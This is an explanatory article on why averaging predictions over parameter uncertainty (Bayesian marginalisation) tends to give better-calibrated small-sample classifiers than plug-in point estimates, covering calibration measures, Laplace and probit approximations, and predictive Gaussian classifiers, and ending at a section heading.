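# Why averaging over parameter uncertainty can make small-sample classifiers better calibrated than point estimates

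## What are a plug-in prediction, a marginalised prediction and calibration?

Marginalisation over parameters is a way to make predictions from a statistical model when the data leave its parameters uncertain. It comes from Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution. It applies to any probabilistic classifier, meaning any model that takes the features of a case (a patient's measurements, the pixels of an image) and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to. The common practice is to find the parameter setting that best fits a set of examples and predict from it as though it were correct. A Bayesian instead averages the predictions of all plausible settings, giving more weight to those the data support. The two procedures give almost the same probabilities when examples are plentiful, but they can differ noticeably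 when there are only a few dozen. In that case, the averaged probabilities often agree better with the frequencies observed later.

### Two predictions from one model

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, is simple enough to show the difference. Let x be the features of a case and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to an intercept, and converts the sum into a probability:

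p(y = 1 | x, θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ))

θ stands for the intercept and all the coefficients. The sum x·θ is the event's logit, or log-odds, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of 4 to 0.98, so equal steps in the logit change the probability less as it nears 1. A neural network with many classes has one logit per class and far more parameters, but the definitions below apply to it unchanged.

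Given a training set D, the likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the outcomes in D. For independent cases it is the product, over the cases, of the probability assigned to what actually happened. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this product largest. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior p(θ), a distribution over parameters chosen before looking at D, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior:

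p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D | θ)

The parameter setting with the highest posterior density is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. If the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so the MAP estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate. Both are point estimates, meaning single settings used in place of the whole distribution. Few models have a posterior with a convenient formula, so practitioners often approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, whose covariance reflects how sharply the posterior curves there. This is called a Laplace approximation.

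From the same posterior one can now predict a new case in two ways. The plug-in prediction puts a point estimate θ̂ into the model:

p(y | x, θ̂)

The marginalised prediction averages the model's output over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) compare these two predictions for clinical risk models. They point out that, under a Laplace approximation, the plug-in prediction is the median of the posterior distribution of a patient's risk, while the marginalised prediction is its mean, which lies nearer to one half. This is because the logit for a new patient has a Gaussian distribution, so its mean and median are equal, and the logistic function preserves the median but not the mean.

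Sadatsafavi and Riley argue for using the mean risk by considering treatment decisions. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a person who would have the event and a harm H to a person who would not. For a person with risk π, the expected gain from treatment is πB − (1 − π)H, which is linear in π. If π is uncertain, the expected gain therefore depends only on its mean, and the best rule is to treat when that mean reaches H/(H + B). A doctor who accepts nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one has a threshold of 10%. If a patient's plug-in risk is 9% and marginalised risk is 11%, the doctor would operate based on the marginalised risk but not the plug-in risk. The argument assumes that the posterior is a sound description of what the data and background knowledge imply, so it does not justify averaging over a bad posterior.

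A coin shows the two predictions with no features in the way. Its only parameter θ is the probability of heads, and it lands heads three times in three tosses. The likelihood is θ³, which is largest at θ = 1, so the maximum likelihood plug-in prediction gives the next toss a probability of 1 of landing heads. Now take a uniform prior, under which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The posterior density is 4θ³, where the factor 4 makes the total probability one, and the marginalised prediction is

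∫₀¹ θ · 4θ³ dθ = 4/5 = 0.8

Under the uniform prior, the marginalised probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. The MAP estimate under this prior is still 1, so the gap arises entirely because the marginalised prediction uses the posterior's mean and the plug-in prediction uses its peak. The gap shrinks as tosses accumulate. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, the plug-in prediction is 1 and the marginalised prediction is 301/302, or about 0.997.

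The figure of 0.8 depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 0.875. With the prior density 6θ(1 − θ), which favours fair coins, the MAP estimate is also 0.8, so a point estimate with a suitable prior can sometimes reach the same number without averaging.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A probability of 1 for heads looks reckless after three tosses, but a single further toss could hardly show that 0.8 was the better number. Testing a probability takes many cases. A classifier f is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability s, a fraction s have the event:

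P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every s that it outputs

Lane (2025) gives a simple example of calibration in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. If a classifier gives ten cases a confidence of 0.7 and is right on seven of them, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its confidence is still off by 0.3 on each case it gets right and by 0.7 on each case it gets wrong.

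The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, grouped by stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were too low.

Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration in which predicted probabilities are further from one half than the matching frequencies. For example, events given a probability of 90% happen 80% of the time, and events given 10% happen 20% of the time. Underconfidence is the reverse. For classifiers with more than two classes, many papers check only the probability given to the most likely class. By that measure, a model is overconfident if its top predictions are correct less often than their probabilities imply.

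A model can be calibrated and still lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to people who have the event than to people who do not. Suppose a disease affects one person in ten, and a model gives everybody a probability of 0.1. The model is calibrated, because one in ten of the people given 0.1 has the disease. It is even 90% accurate when read as a yes-or-no answer, since it always answers no. But it is useless, because it cannot tell one patient from another. A model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing every probability from a good cancer model by 100. The ranking of patients and every measure based on ranks stay the same, but the probabilities are now far too low.

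A calibrated model can also be wrong about identifiable groups, because calibration only requires the predicted probability to match the observed frequency among all the people who receive the same prediction. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to smokers whose risk is 0.4 and to equally many non-smokers whose risk is 0.2. It is calibrated at 0.3 because the average risk across the two groups is 0.3. Van Calster and colleagues use "strong calibration" for the stricter requirement that predictions be correct for every combination of features, which they regard as unachievable in practice.

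### The measures, on one small example

Suppose a classifier predicts an event with probability 0.9 in 50 of 100 test cases, and the event occurs in 40 of them. It predicts the event with probability 0.1 in the other 50, and the event occurs in 10 of them. This classifier is overconfident. Some of the usual measures don't show this, and the rest show it in different ways.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability. Here it has two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2), where perfect calibration would put both on the diagonal. Real classifiers output many distinct values, so an analyst first sorts the predictions into bins and plots one point per bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal:

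ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, ȳₖ the observed frequency there and p̄ₖ the mean prediction. In the example it is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.1.

Medical statisticians more often report two other numbers. The O/E ratio divides the number of events observed by the number that the predictions imply:

O/E = Σᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

The example has 50 events, and the predictions imply 45 + 5 = 50, so O/E is a perfect 1. Overstated high risks and understated low risks have cancelled out. The calibration slope picks up what the ratio misses. It is the coefficient b in a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predicted logits:

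logit P(yᵢ = 1) = a + b · logit(pᵢ)

A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20 and the logit of the observed 0.8 is 1.39, so the slope is 1.39/2.20 = 0.63.

A model can also have a good slope but a poor O/E ratio. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women from a later study than the one used to develop it. Its slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, so the predicted risks had about the right spread. But its O/E ratio was 1.23, meaning that 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted, so the risks were too low overall.

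Log loss and the Brier score work case by case and need no bins:

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both scores. In the example, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the Brier sum if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average Brier score is 0.17, and the log loss is 0.545. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

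The Brier score also splits into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973. Let a fraction wₖ of the cases receive the prediction pₖ, and let qₖ be the frequency of events among them. The expected squared error in that group is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the short derivation: multiply out, add and subtract qₖ², and the expression becomes (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Summing over the groups gives

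Brier score = Σₖ wₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² + Σₖ wₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The sum on the left is the calibration term, which is zero for a calibrated classifier. The sum on the right is the refinement term, which is small when the classifier sorts cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens. Changing the probabilities assigned to the groups does not affect it. In the example, the calibration term is 0.01 and the refinement term is 0.16. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score, including log loss, splits in a similar way.

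The table compares the example classifier with two alternatives on the same 100 cases: a repaired version that outputs 0.8 and 0.2, and a forecaster who gives every case the base rate of 0.5.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | O/E | Slope | Log loss | Brier | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 80% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.545 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
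| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for all | 50% | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

### Why two measures can disagree

From the first row of the table to the last, the ECE improves from 0.10 to 0, but the Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.25. They move in opposite directions because the ECE corresponds to the calibration term alone, while the Brier score also includes the refinement term. The base-rate forecaster in the last row is slightly better calibrated but has no discrimination.

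The same thing happens in published work. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that had achieved very low calibration error. The method, class-wise histogram binning, replaces each class probability with the observed frequency in its bin and does not rescale the results to sum to one. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the calibration term to a seventh of its former value, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Even the calibration gain depended on checking each class separately, and the method's calibration error was large when Resin assessed all the class probabilities together.

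Measures that score only yes-or-no decisions can mislead too. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, log loss and the Brier score improved, but classification accuracy at the recommended 10% threshold got markedly worse. The original model had understated the risks, so recalibration moved more women above the threshold, including some with benign tumours. Accuracy weights these false alarms and missed cancers equally, although the 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

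Log loss and the Brier score can also rank models differently. Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020), in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, note that log loss penalises confident errors most heavily. Suppose 99 of 100 cases have the event. A model that gives every case 0.9999 has a Brier score of 0.0100 and a log loss of 0.092. A model that gives every case 0.95 has a worse Brier score, 0.0115, but a better log loss, 0.081. The single miss adds 9.2 to the first model's total log loss, but it can add at most 1 to the total squared error. The coin's plug-in prediction is the extreme case, since one tail after a prediction of certain heads makes the log loss infinite. The gap between the same plug-in and marginalised predictions can therefore look larger in log loss than in Brier score.

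### Measuring calibration on few test cases

The ECE also tends to be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, especially when test cases are scarce. It averages absolute gaps, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a calibrated model gives every case in a bin a probability of 0.7. With one case in the bin, the gap is 0.3 or 0.7, and its expected value is 0.42. With ten cases the expected gap is still 0.11, and it takes about a thousand to bring it down to 0.01.

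Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give the size of this bias for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, with K equal bins and n test cases, the expected measured error is close to K/(6n). The 6 appears because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over that range. With 15 bins and 200 cases the formula gives 0.0125, which is the squared gap when every prediction is off by about 0.11. Fewer bins reduce the bias, but wider bins can hide real miscalibration, because predictions that are too high and too low within one bin cancel.

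Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated this situation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They drew confidence scores from the distribution that a real image network produces, generated outcomes so that the scores were exactly calibrated, and measured the ECE with 15 bins on samples of 200, repeating this a million times. The measured error was systematically large. They also found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the measured ECE can understate the difference between a good method and a poor one. For example, if the true frequency in the bin of ten cases is 0.7, a model that predicts 0.7 has an expected gap of 0.11, and a model that predicts 0.9 has an expected gap of 0.21. The measured difference between them is less than half of the real difference in calibration, which is 0.20.

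Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration on a real classifier in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*. They trained ResNet-110, an older image network, on CIFAR-100 and computed its ECE from all 10,000 test labels, which they treated as the true value. They then repeated the assessment with only 100 or 1,000 of the labels. With 100, the standard estimate was far too high, and the uncertainty in each bin was too large to establish whether the network was miscalibrated. With 1,000, they could conclude that it was overconfident wherever its confidence exceeded 0.3.

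As in the coin calculation, they treated the accuracy in each bin as an unknown probability, gave it a weak prior centred on the network's own stated confidence, and updated it on the labels. They then drew samples of the ECE from the resulting posterior. With 20 labels from CIFAR-100, the average error of the estimated ECE was 26% of the true value, compared with 77% for a baseline close to the standard estimate. With 100 labels the improvement was slight, from 26% to 22%. The prior favours good calibration, so it helps most where chance alone would otherwise produce apparent calibration error. On DBpedia, a text dataset where the classifier was 99% accurate, the estimate from 100 labels was still off by an average of 126% of the true value.

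Newer estimators don't use bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the test cases by predicted probability, multiply each case's error y − p by the error of its neighbour in the list, and average the products. Chance errors in neighbouring cases are independent, so they cancel on average, but miscalibration that the neighbours share does not. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error. The estimate is still noisy, however. For a calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, their large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.018 at 100 cases, which is larger than the true value of 0.01 for a model whose every prediction is off by 0.1.

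In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the test data and measure how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction can only make the model look better calibrated than it is, so the estimated calibration error is too low on average. In their benchmark of 17 estimators for two-class problems, most of those that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the ordinary calibration error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the new method. However, the smallest test set had 915 cases, and plain ECE with equally filled bins did about as well as the main version of V-ECE on that measure. Neither paper offers a way to estimate calibration reliably from 100 cases. Chatterjee and Barber also state a theorem that no estimator of the ECE can have guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about how the miscalibration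 varies.

### Small training sets and small test sets

A small training set leaves a classifier's parameters uncertain, and marginalisation averages over that uncertainty. A small test set is a separate problem, because it makes the classifier's calibration hard to measure. The two often occur together, as when a hospital has to divide 150 patients between fitting and testing. A simulation can separate them by training on 50 cases and testing on 100,000, so that almost all the measured miscalibration comes from the predictions rather than from chance variation in the test set.

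When real data are scarce for both training and testing, log loss and the Brier score are safer than the ECE for comparing two kinds of prediction. Each is an average over test cases, so its expected value is correct at any sample size, and scoring both predictions on the same cases removes some of the noise. Alasalmi and colleagues considered calibration plots of limited use on small datasets, so they relied on log loss and squared error. They also added an artificial dataset of 200 cases for which they could calculate the true probabilities and compare the predictions with them.

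## How does averaging over parameters change a predicted probability?

Averaging moved the coin's probability of heads from 1 to 0.8. Similarly, in logistic regression the marginalised prediction is usually closer to one half than the plug-in prediction. The size of the shift varies between cases because the training data determine some cases' logits much more precisely than others. A short calculation gives the shift for a particular case by reducing the posterior over all the parameters to a distribution over one number, that case's logit.

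### From uncertain parameters to an uncertain logit

The calculation usually starts with a Laplace approximation to the posterior. Define the energy of a parameter setting as

E(θ) = −ln [p(θ) · p(D | θ)]

The energy is lowest at the MAP estimate θ̂. The slope is zero there, so a Taylor expansion around that point has no linear term:

E(θ) ≈ E(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ̂, which measures how sharply the energy rises in each direction. A Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ = H⁻¹ has exactly this quadratic energy, up to a constant, so it serves as the approximate posterior. In logistic regression

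H = H₀ + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training cases, pᵢ is the plug-in probability for case i, and H₀ is the contribution of the prior (zero if the prior is flat). Every case adds curvature, and a case with pᵢ near one half adds the most. Take a model with only an intercept, a flat prior and ten cases, five of which have the event. Then H is 10 × ¼ = 2.5 and the variance of the intercept is 0.4. With a thousand cases the variance would be 0.004.

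A new case with features x has the logit a = xᵀθ. This is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with

mean μ = xᵀθ̂ and variance s² = xᵀΣx

Writing σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) for the logistic function, the plug-in prediction is σ(μ) and the marginalised prediction is

p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ ∫ σ(a) N(a; μ, s²) da

The integral over every parameter is now an integral over one variable, which a computer can evaluate to high precision (University of Edinburgh course notes). Sadatsafavi and Riley use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a weighted sum of σ at 20 to 30 fixed points. To use such a model, a hospital would need only θ̂, Σ and those fixed points.

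The Gaussian can approximate the posterior poorly when data are scarce. The University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian logistic regression and Laplace approximations* gives a deliberately difficult example with one unknown weight w, a standard Gaussian prior and a single observation whose likelihood is σ(10 − 20w). That observation makes values of w much above 0.5 very unlikely. But the likelihood is almost flat around the posterior's peak, which stays close to 0, so the Laplace approximation is nearly identical to the prior. It assigns a probability of about 31% to w > 0.5, when the true probability is under 2%. With many cases per parameter, the posterior narrows, so the quadratic expansion needs to be accurate only over a smaller range and such errors shrink.

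### Why the average lies nearer to one half

The logistic function is concave for positive logits and convex for negative ones. If the whole posterior of a logit lay above zero, Jensen's inequality would guarantee that the average probability is at most the probability at the average logit. Sadatsafavi and Riley appeal to this inequality, though the version they print has its sign reversed for positive logits. The inequality is not enough by itself for a Gaussian posterior, because a Gaussian always extends to both sides of zero. With μ = 3 and s = 2, for instance, about 7% of the posterior lies below zero, where the function is convex.

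A proof that covers the whole Gaussian pairs each logit μ + t with its mirror image μ − t, which has the same density. Since σ(a) = ½ + ½ tanh(a/2), the addition formula for tanh gives

σ(μ + t) + σ(μ − t) = 1 + sinh μ / (cosh μ + cosh t)

At t = 0 the right side is 2σ(μ), twice the plug-in prediction. Let μ be positive. Then sinh μ is positive, and cosh t grows as t moves away from zero in either direction, so the fraction shrinks. Every pair with t ≠ 0 therefore has an average below σ(μ), and so the average over the whole Gaussian is also below σ(μ). The fraction never reaches zero, so the average stays above ½. A larger s² spreads t further from zero and brings the average closer to ½. For negative μ, sinh μ is negative, so the average lies above σ(μ) but below ½.

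The proof uses only the symmetry of the distribution around μ, so it holds for any symmetric posterior of the logit. With a skewed posterior, averaging can instead move the prediction further from one half. Suppose a logit is 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Predicting from the more probable value gives 0.62, while averaging the two predicted probabilities gives 0.66.

### The probit formula and MacKay's approximation

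The average of a logistic function over a Gaussian has no exact closed form. The average of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, does have one. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z is at most a. If a is itself Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², then Z − a is Gaussian with mean −μ and variance 1 + s², and the probability that it is at most zero is

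∫ Φ(a) N(a; μ, s²) da = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²))

This answers the question exactly for probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression that uses Φ to turn a sum into a probability. Logistic regression needs an extra step, which the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains. Stretch Φ horizontally until its slope at zero matches that of the logistic function. The logistic slope there is ¼, and the slope of Φ(λa) is λ/√(2π), so λ = √(π/8), or about 0.63. The two curves then differ by at most 0.02 anywhere, according to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021). Applying the exact formula to the stretched Φ, and then replacing Φ by the logistic function again, gives

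p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Changing back to the logistic function at the end largely cancels the error from replacing it with the stretched Φ. For example, at μ = 3 and s² = 0.25 the true average is 0.947. The full formula gives 0.946, while stopping at the stretched Φ gives 0.964, which is even higher than the plug-in prediction of 0.953.

The table shows the effect of increasing uncertainty on a case whose plug-in probability is 0.953.

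| Logit variance s², with μ = 3 | Average by numerical integration | Average by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 0.25 | 0.947 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.867 |
| 16 | 0.753 | 0.752 |

A variance of 4 represents a lot of uncertainty, since the central 95% of the posterior then runs from a logit of −0.9 to 6.9, or a probability of 0.28 to 0.999. Smaller variances can still matter near a treatment threshold. For the patient whose risk rose from 9% to 11% in the surgical example, the formula implies a logit variance of about 0.57. Sadatsafavi and Riley compared the formula with quadrature on data from a large trial of heart-attack treatments and found nearly identical performance. In a few settings the formula did slightly better, which they suggest may be because its error happened to offset some misspecification.

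The formula is usually named after David MacKay. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), he argued that a classifier's output should come from marginalising over the posterior of its parameters, proposed a simple approximation to the integral, and reported that it improved performance. He called the effect a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs. The paper also used the Bayesian framework to choose the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts as a Gaussian prior. That choice affects moderation too, because a stronger penalty adds curvature to H and so reduces s².

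The approximation is slightly older. Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990), in *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures*, worked on expert systems that store knowledge as a network of conditional probabilities. They wanted to treat those probabilities as imprecise and make them more precise as cases accumulated in a database. One of their examples was a model of the logistic regression type.

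### Moderation differs from case to case

The formula divides a case's logit by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² depends on the case's features, so averaging can change how cases rank. A patient with μ = 3 and s² = 4 has a plug-in probability of 0.953, while one with μ = 2.5 and s² = 0.25 has a plug-in probability of 0.924. Their marginalised probabilities are 0.870 and 0.917, which reverses their order. A simple recalibration that divides every logit by the same fixed number cannot change the order.

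The plug-in and marginalised probabilities differ most far from the training data. Suppose a model has one feature x, no intercept, and a Gaussian posterior for the slope with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The logit then has mean x and variance x²/4. At x = 1 the plug-in probability is 0.73 and the marginalised probability is 0.72. At x = 4 they are 0.98 and 0.93. As x increases further, the plug-in probability tends to 1, but the marginalised probability levels off at 0.977, the posterior probability that the slope is positive. Increasing x doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the slope's sign, and if the slope were negative, the event would almost never happen at very large x. MacKay's formula levels off slightly too low, at 0.961.

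With two features, the same effect is visible in a plot. The Edinburgh notes reproduce a figure from MacKay's textbook that shows contours of equal probability. The plug-in prediction has straight, parallel contours whatever the weights. The contours of the marginalised prediction curve away from the decision boundary as they leave the training data, because parameter settings that give similar predictions near the data give different ones further out. Sadatsafavi and Riley tried to keep the convenience of a single equation by fitting a second logistic regression to the marginalised probabilities. This generally lost some performance, as one would expect when parallel contours are used to approximate curved ones.

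Averaging does not move the 0.5 contour. By the pairing argument, the averaged probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when μ exceeds zero, so a binary logistic regression with a Laplace approximation assigns every case to the same class before and after averaging. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 also stays the same, so any improvement has to come from better probabilities or from decisions at other thresholds.

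Averaging can also disturb the plug-in predictions' agreement with the total number of events in the training data. An unpenalised logistic regression with an intercept always has an O/E ratio of exactly 1 on that data. If the event is rare, most logits are negative, so averaging raises most of the risks and the predicted total exceeds the observed total. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe this as trading exact agreement in the total for better predictions for individuals.

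### Several classes and nonlinear models

A classifier with more than two classes usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, explain why averaging this over Gaussian logits is hard. If logit k has mean μₖ and variance sₖ², the average of its exponential is simply exp(μₖ + sₖ²/2). But the softmax is a ratio of random quantities, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Treating the two as equal gives softmax(μ + s²/2), which removes moderation altogether when all the classes have the same variance, because the variance terms cancel and leave the plug-in prediction softmax(μ).

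A common alternative, which Mark Gibbs proposed in 1998, divides each class's logit by its own √(1 + πsₖ²/8) before applying the softmax. The blog post *Convolution of Gaussians and the Probit Integral* (2022) derives this formula and notes that some steps may be quite loose. One of them ignores correlations between logits. Suppose three classes have mean logits 3, 0 and 0, and the only uncertainty is a shared shift with variance 4 that raises or lowers all three equally. This shift doesn't affect the softmax, so the correct average for the top class is the plug-in value of 0.91, but Gibbs's formula gives 0.76.

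With several classes, exact averaging can move probabilities further from equality. Suppose classes B and C have logits fixed at 0, and class A has a logit with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 3. The plug-in probabilities are 0.31 for A and 0.34 for each of the others. After averaging, they are 0.41 for A and 0.30 for each of the others. This happens because A gets most of the probability when its logit is high, while B and C split most of it when A's logit is low. Averaging can therefore change the predicted class and raise the top probability.

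Practitioners often use Monte Carlo sampling instead of formulas. They draw many sets of logits, apply the softmax to each and average the results. To avoid the computation this takes for classifiers with many classes, Mucsányi and colleagues replace the exponential inside the softmax with Φ or the logistic function, whose averages have exact or approximate formulas, and then divide by the sum as before. On synthetic logits, their closed forms came closer to the true averages than earlier closed forms had. However, replacing the exponential changes the classifier itself, so the method is not simply a better way to average an existing softmax.

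Neural networks add a difficulty because their logits are not linear in their weights. A Gaussian over the weights no longer implies a Gaussian over the logit, and averaging can move the 0.5 boundary even with two classes. One remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. Another is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, since the logits are linear in them. Researchers have used Laplace approximations of this general type even for fine-tuned language models. A neural network's posterior also has many separate peaks, and a Gaussian centred on one of them leaves out the rest.

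### Averaging when each class has its own Gaussian

Some classifiers model the features rather than modelling the class probability directly. They fit a probability density fₖ(x) to the training cases of each class and apply Bayes' rule, so the probability of class k is proportional to fₖ(x) times the class's prior probability. If each density is Gaussian, the uncertain parameters are each class's mean and variance, and one can average over them exactly.

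Consider one feature and one class with n training cases, sample mean x̄ and sample variance v̂. Start with a flat prior on the true mean and a prior on the true variance v proportional to 1/v, which is flat in ln v. Given v, the posterior of the mean is Gaussian with variance v/n. A new case varies around that mean with variance v, so its predictive distribution is Gaussian around x̄ with variance v(1 + 1/n). But v is unknown too, and its posterior is such that (n − 1)v̂/v has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Averaging the Gaussian over these possible variances gives a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom:

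f(x) ∝ [1 + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)(1 + 1/n)v̂)]^(−n/2)

It has heavier tails than a Gaussian, because some of the plausible variances are much larger than the sample variance.

Take two classes with five training cases each, sample means 0 and 4, sample standard deviations of 1 and equal prior probabilities. A new case sits at x = 4, on the mean of the second class. The plug-in odds in favour of that class are e^(4²/2) = e⁸, or 2981 to 1. The averaged density is a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom and scale √1.2, and the odds become

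(1 + 16/4.8)^(5/2) ≈ 39 to 1

Averaging lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.975. Strict maximum likelihood would give even more extreme odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, because it divides the sum of squared deviations by 5 instead of 4. Most of the correction comes from uncertainty about the variances. If both variances were known to be 1 and only the means were uncertain, the averaged odds would be 786 to 1.

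The gap closes slowly as the sample grows. With the same sample means and standard deviations but 50 cases per class, the averaged odds are about 1036 to 1, still only a third of the plug-in figure. With 500 per class, they are about 2630 to 1. These odds are all for a point far from the other class, where the result depends on the tails of the densities. At x = 2, halfway between the means, both methods give even odds at any sample size.

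Beyond the second class, the two methods give very different odds. At x = 10 the plug-in odds for the second class are e³², nearly 80 trillion to 1, although the point is six standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The averaged odds peak at about 60 to 1 near x = 5 and fall to 11 to 1 at x = 10. A point so far from both classes is poor evidence for either, since the true variances may be much larger than the estimates.

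Averaging also moves the boundary between the classes if one class has more data. With 5 cases in the first class and 50 in the second, but the same sample means and standard deviations, the averaged odds at x = 2 are about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the first class. The class with fewer cases has the wider predictive density, so its probability rises in the region between the two classes.

The predicted probability also depends on the prior. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (2025) uses the same approach to classify land cover, with a prior on each class's covariance that is partly set from the training data. The resulting t distribution has n + 3 degrees of freedom instead of n − 1, so its tails are thinner. For the two samples of five cases, that paper's formula gives odds of about 596 to 1 at x = 4, compared with 39 to 1 under the prior proportional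 to 1/v.

Geisser published this method in 1964, for any number of classes and features and for several assumptions about which parameters are known. Christensen and Johnson (2008), in *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*, trace his wider programme of judging statistical methods by their predictions to this work. With several features, the averaged density is a multivariate t. Pavlenko and Rios (2017), in *Graphical posterior predictive classifier*, derive it from a standard prior for the mean and covariance. Statisticians came to call plug-in classification "estimative" and averaged classification "predictive", and Aitchison, Habbema and Kay used these terms when they compared the two in 1977. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, gives each approach its own chapter. He was helping to build software that read handwritten and printed symbols on maps, and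 he describes labelled training examples as a frequent bottleneck.

*Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) recounts a result that John Aitchison proved in 1975 for a Gaussian with known variance. Whatever the true mean, averaging under a flat prior gives a smaller expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density than the maximum likelihood plug-in does. This divergence is the extra log loss a forecaster expects from using the wrong density. For one feature and n cases, its expected value is ½ ln(1 + 1/n) with averaging and 1/(2n) with the plug-in. With five cases, these are 0.091 and 0.100, a modest gain. If the variance is also unknown, the values are 0.219 for the Student t that averaging produces and 0.565 for a Gaussian with the sample mean and variance. These figures concern the density of the features within one class, so they make better class probabilities likely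 but do not guarantee them.

The Student t is not always the best choice either. With three or more features, a different prior gives an averaged density with lower expected divergence whatever the true parameter values, according to *On efficient prediction and predictive density estimation for spherically symmetric models* (2018).

### The MAP estimate depends on how the parameter is written

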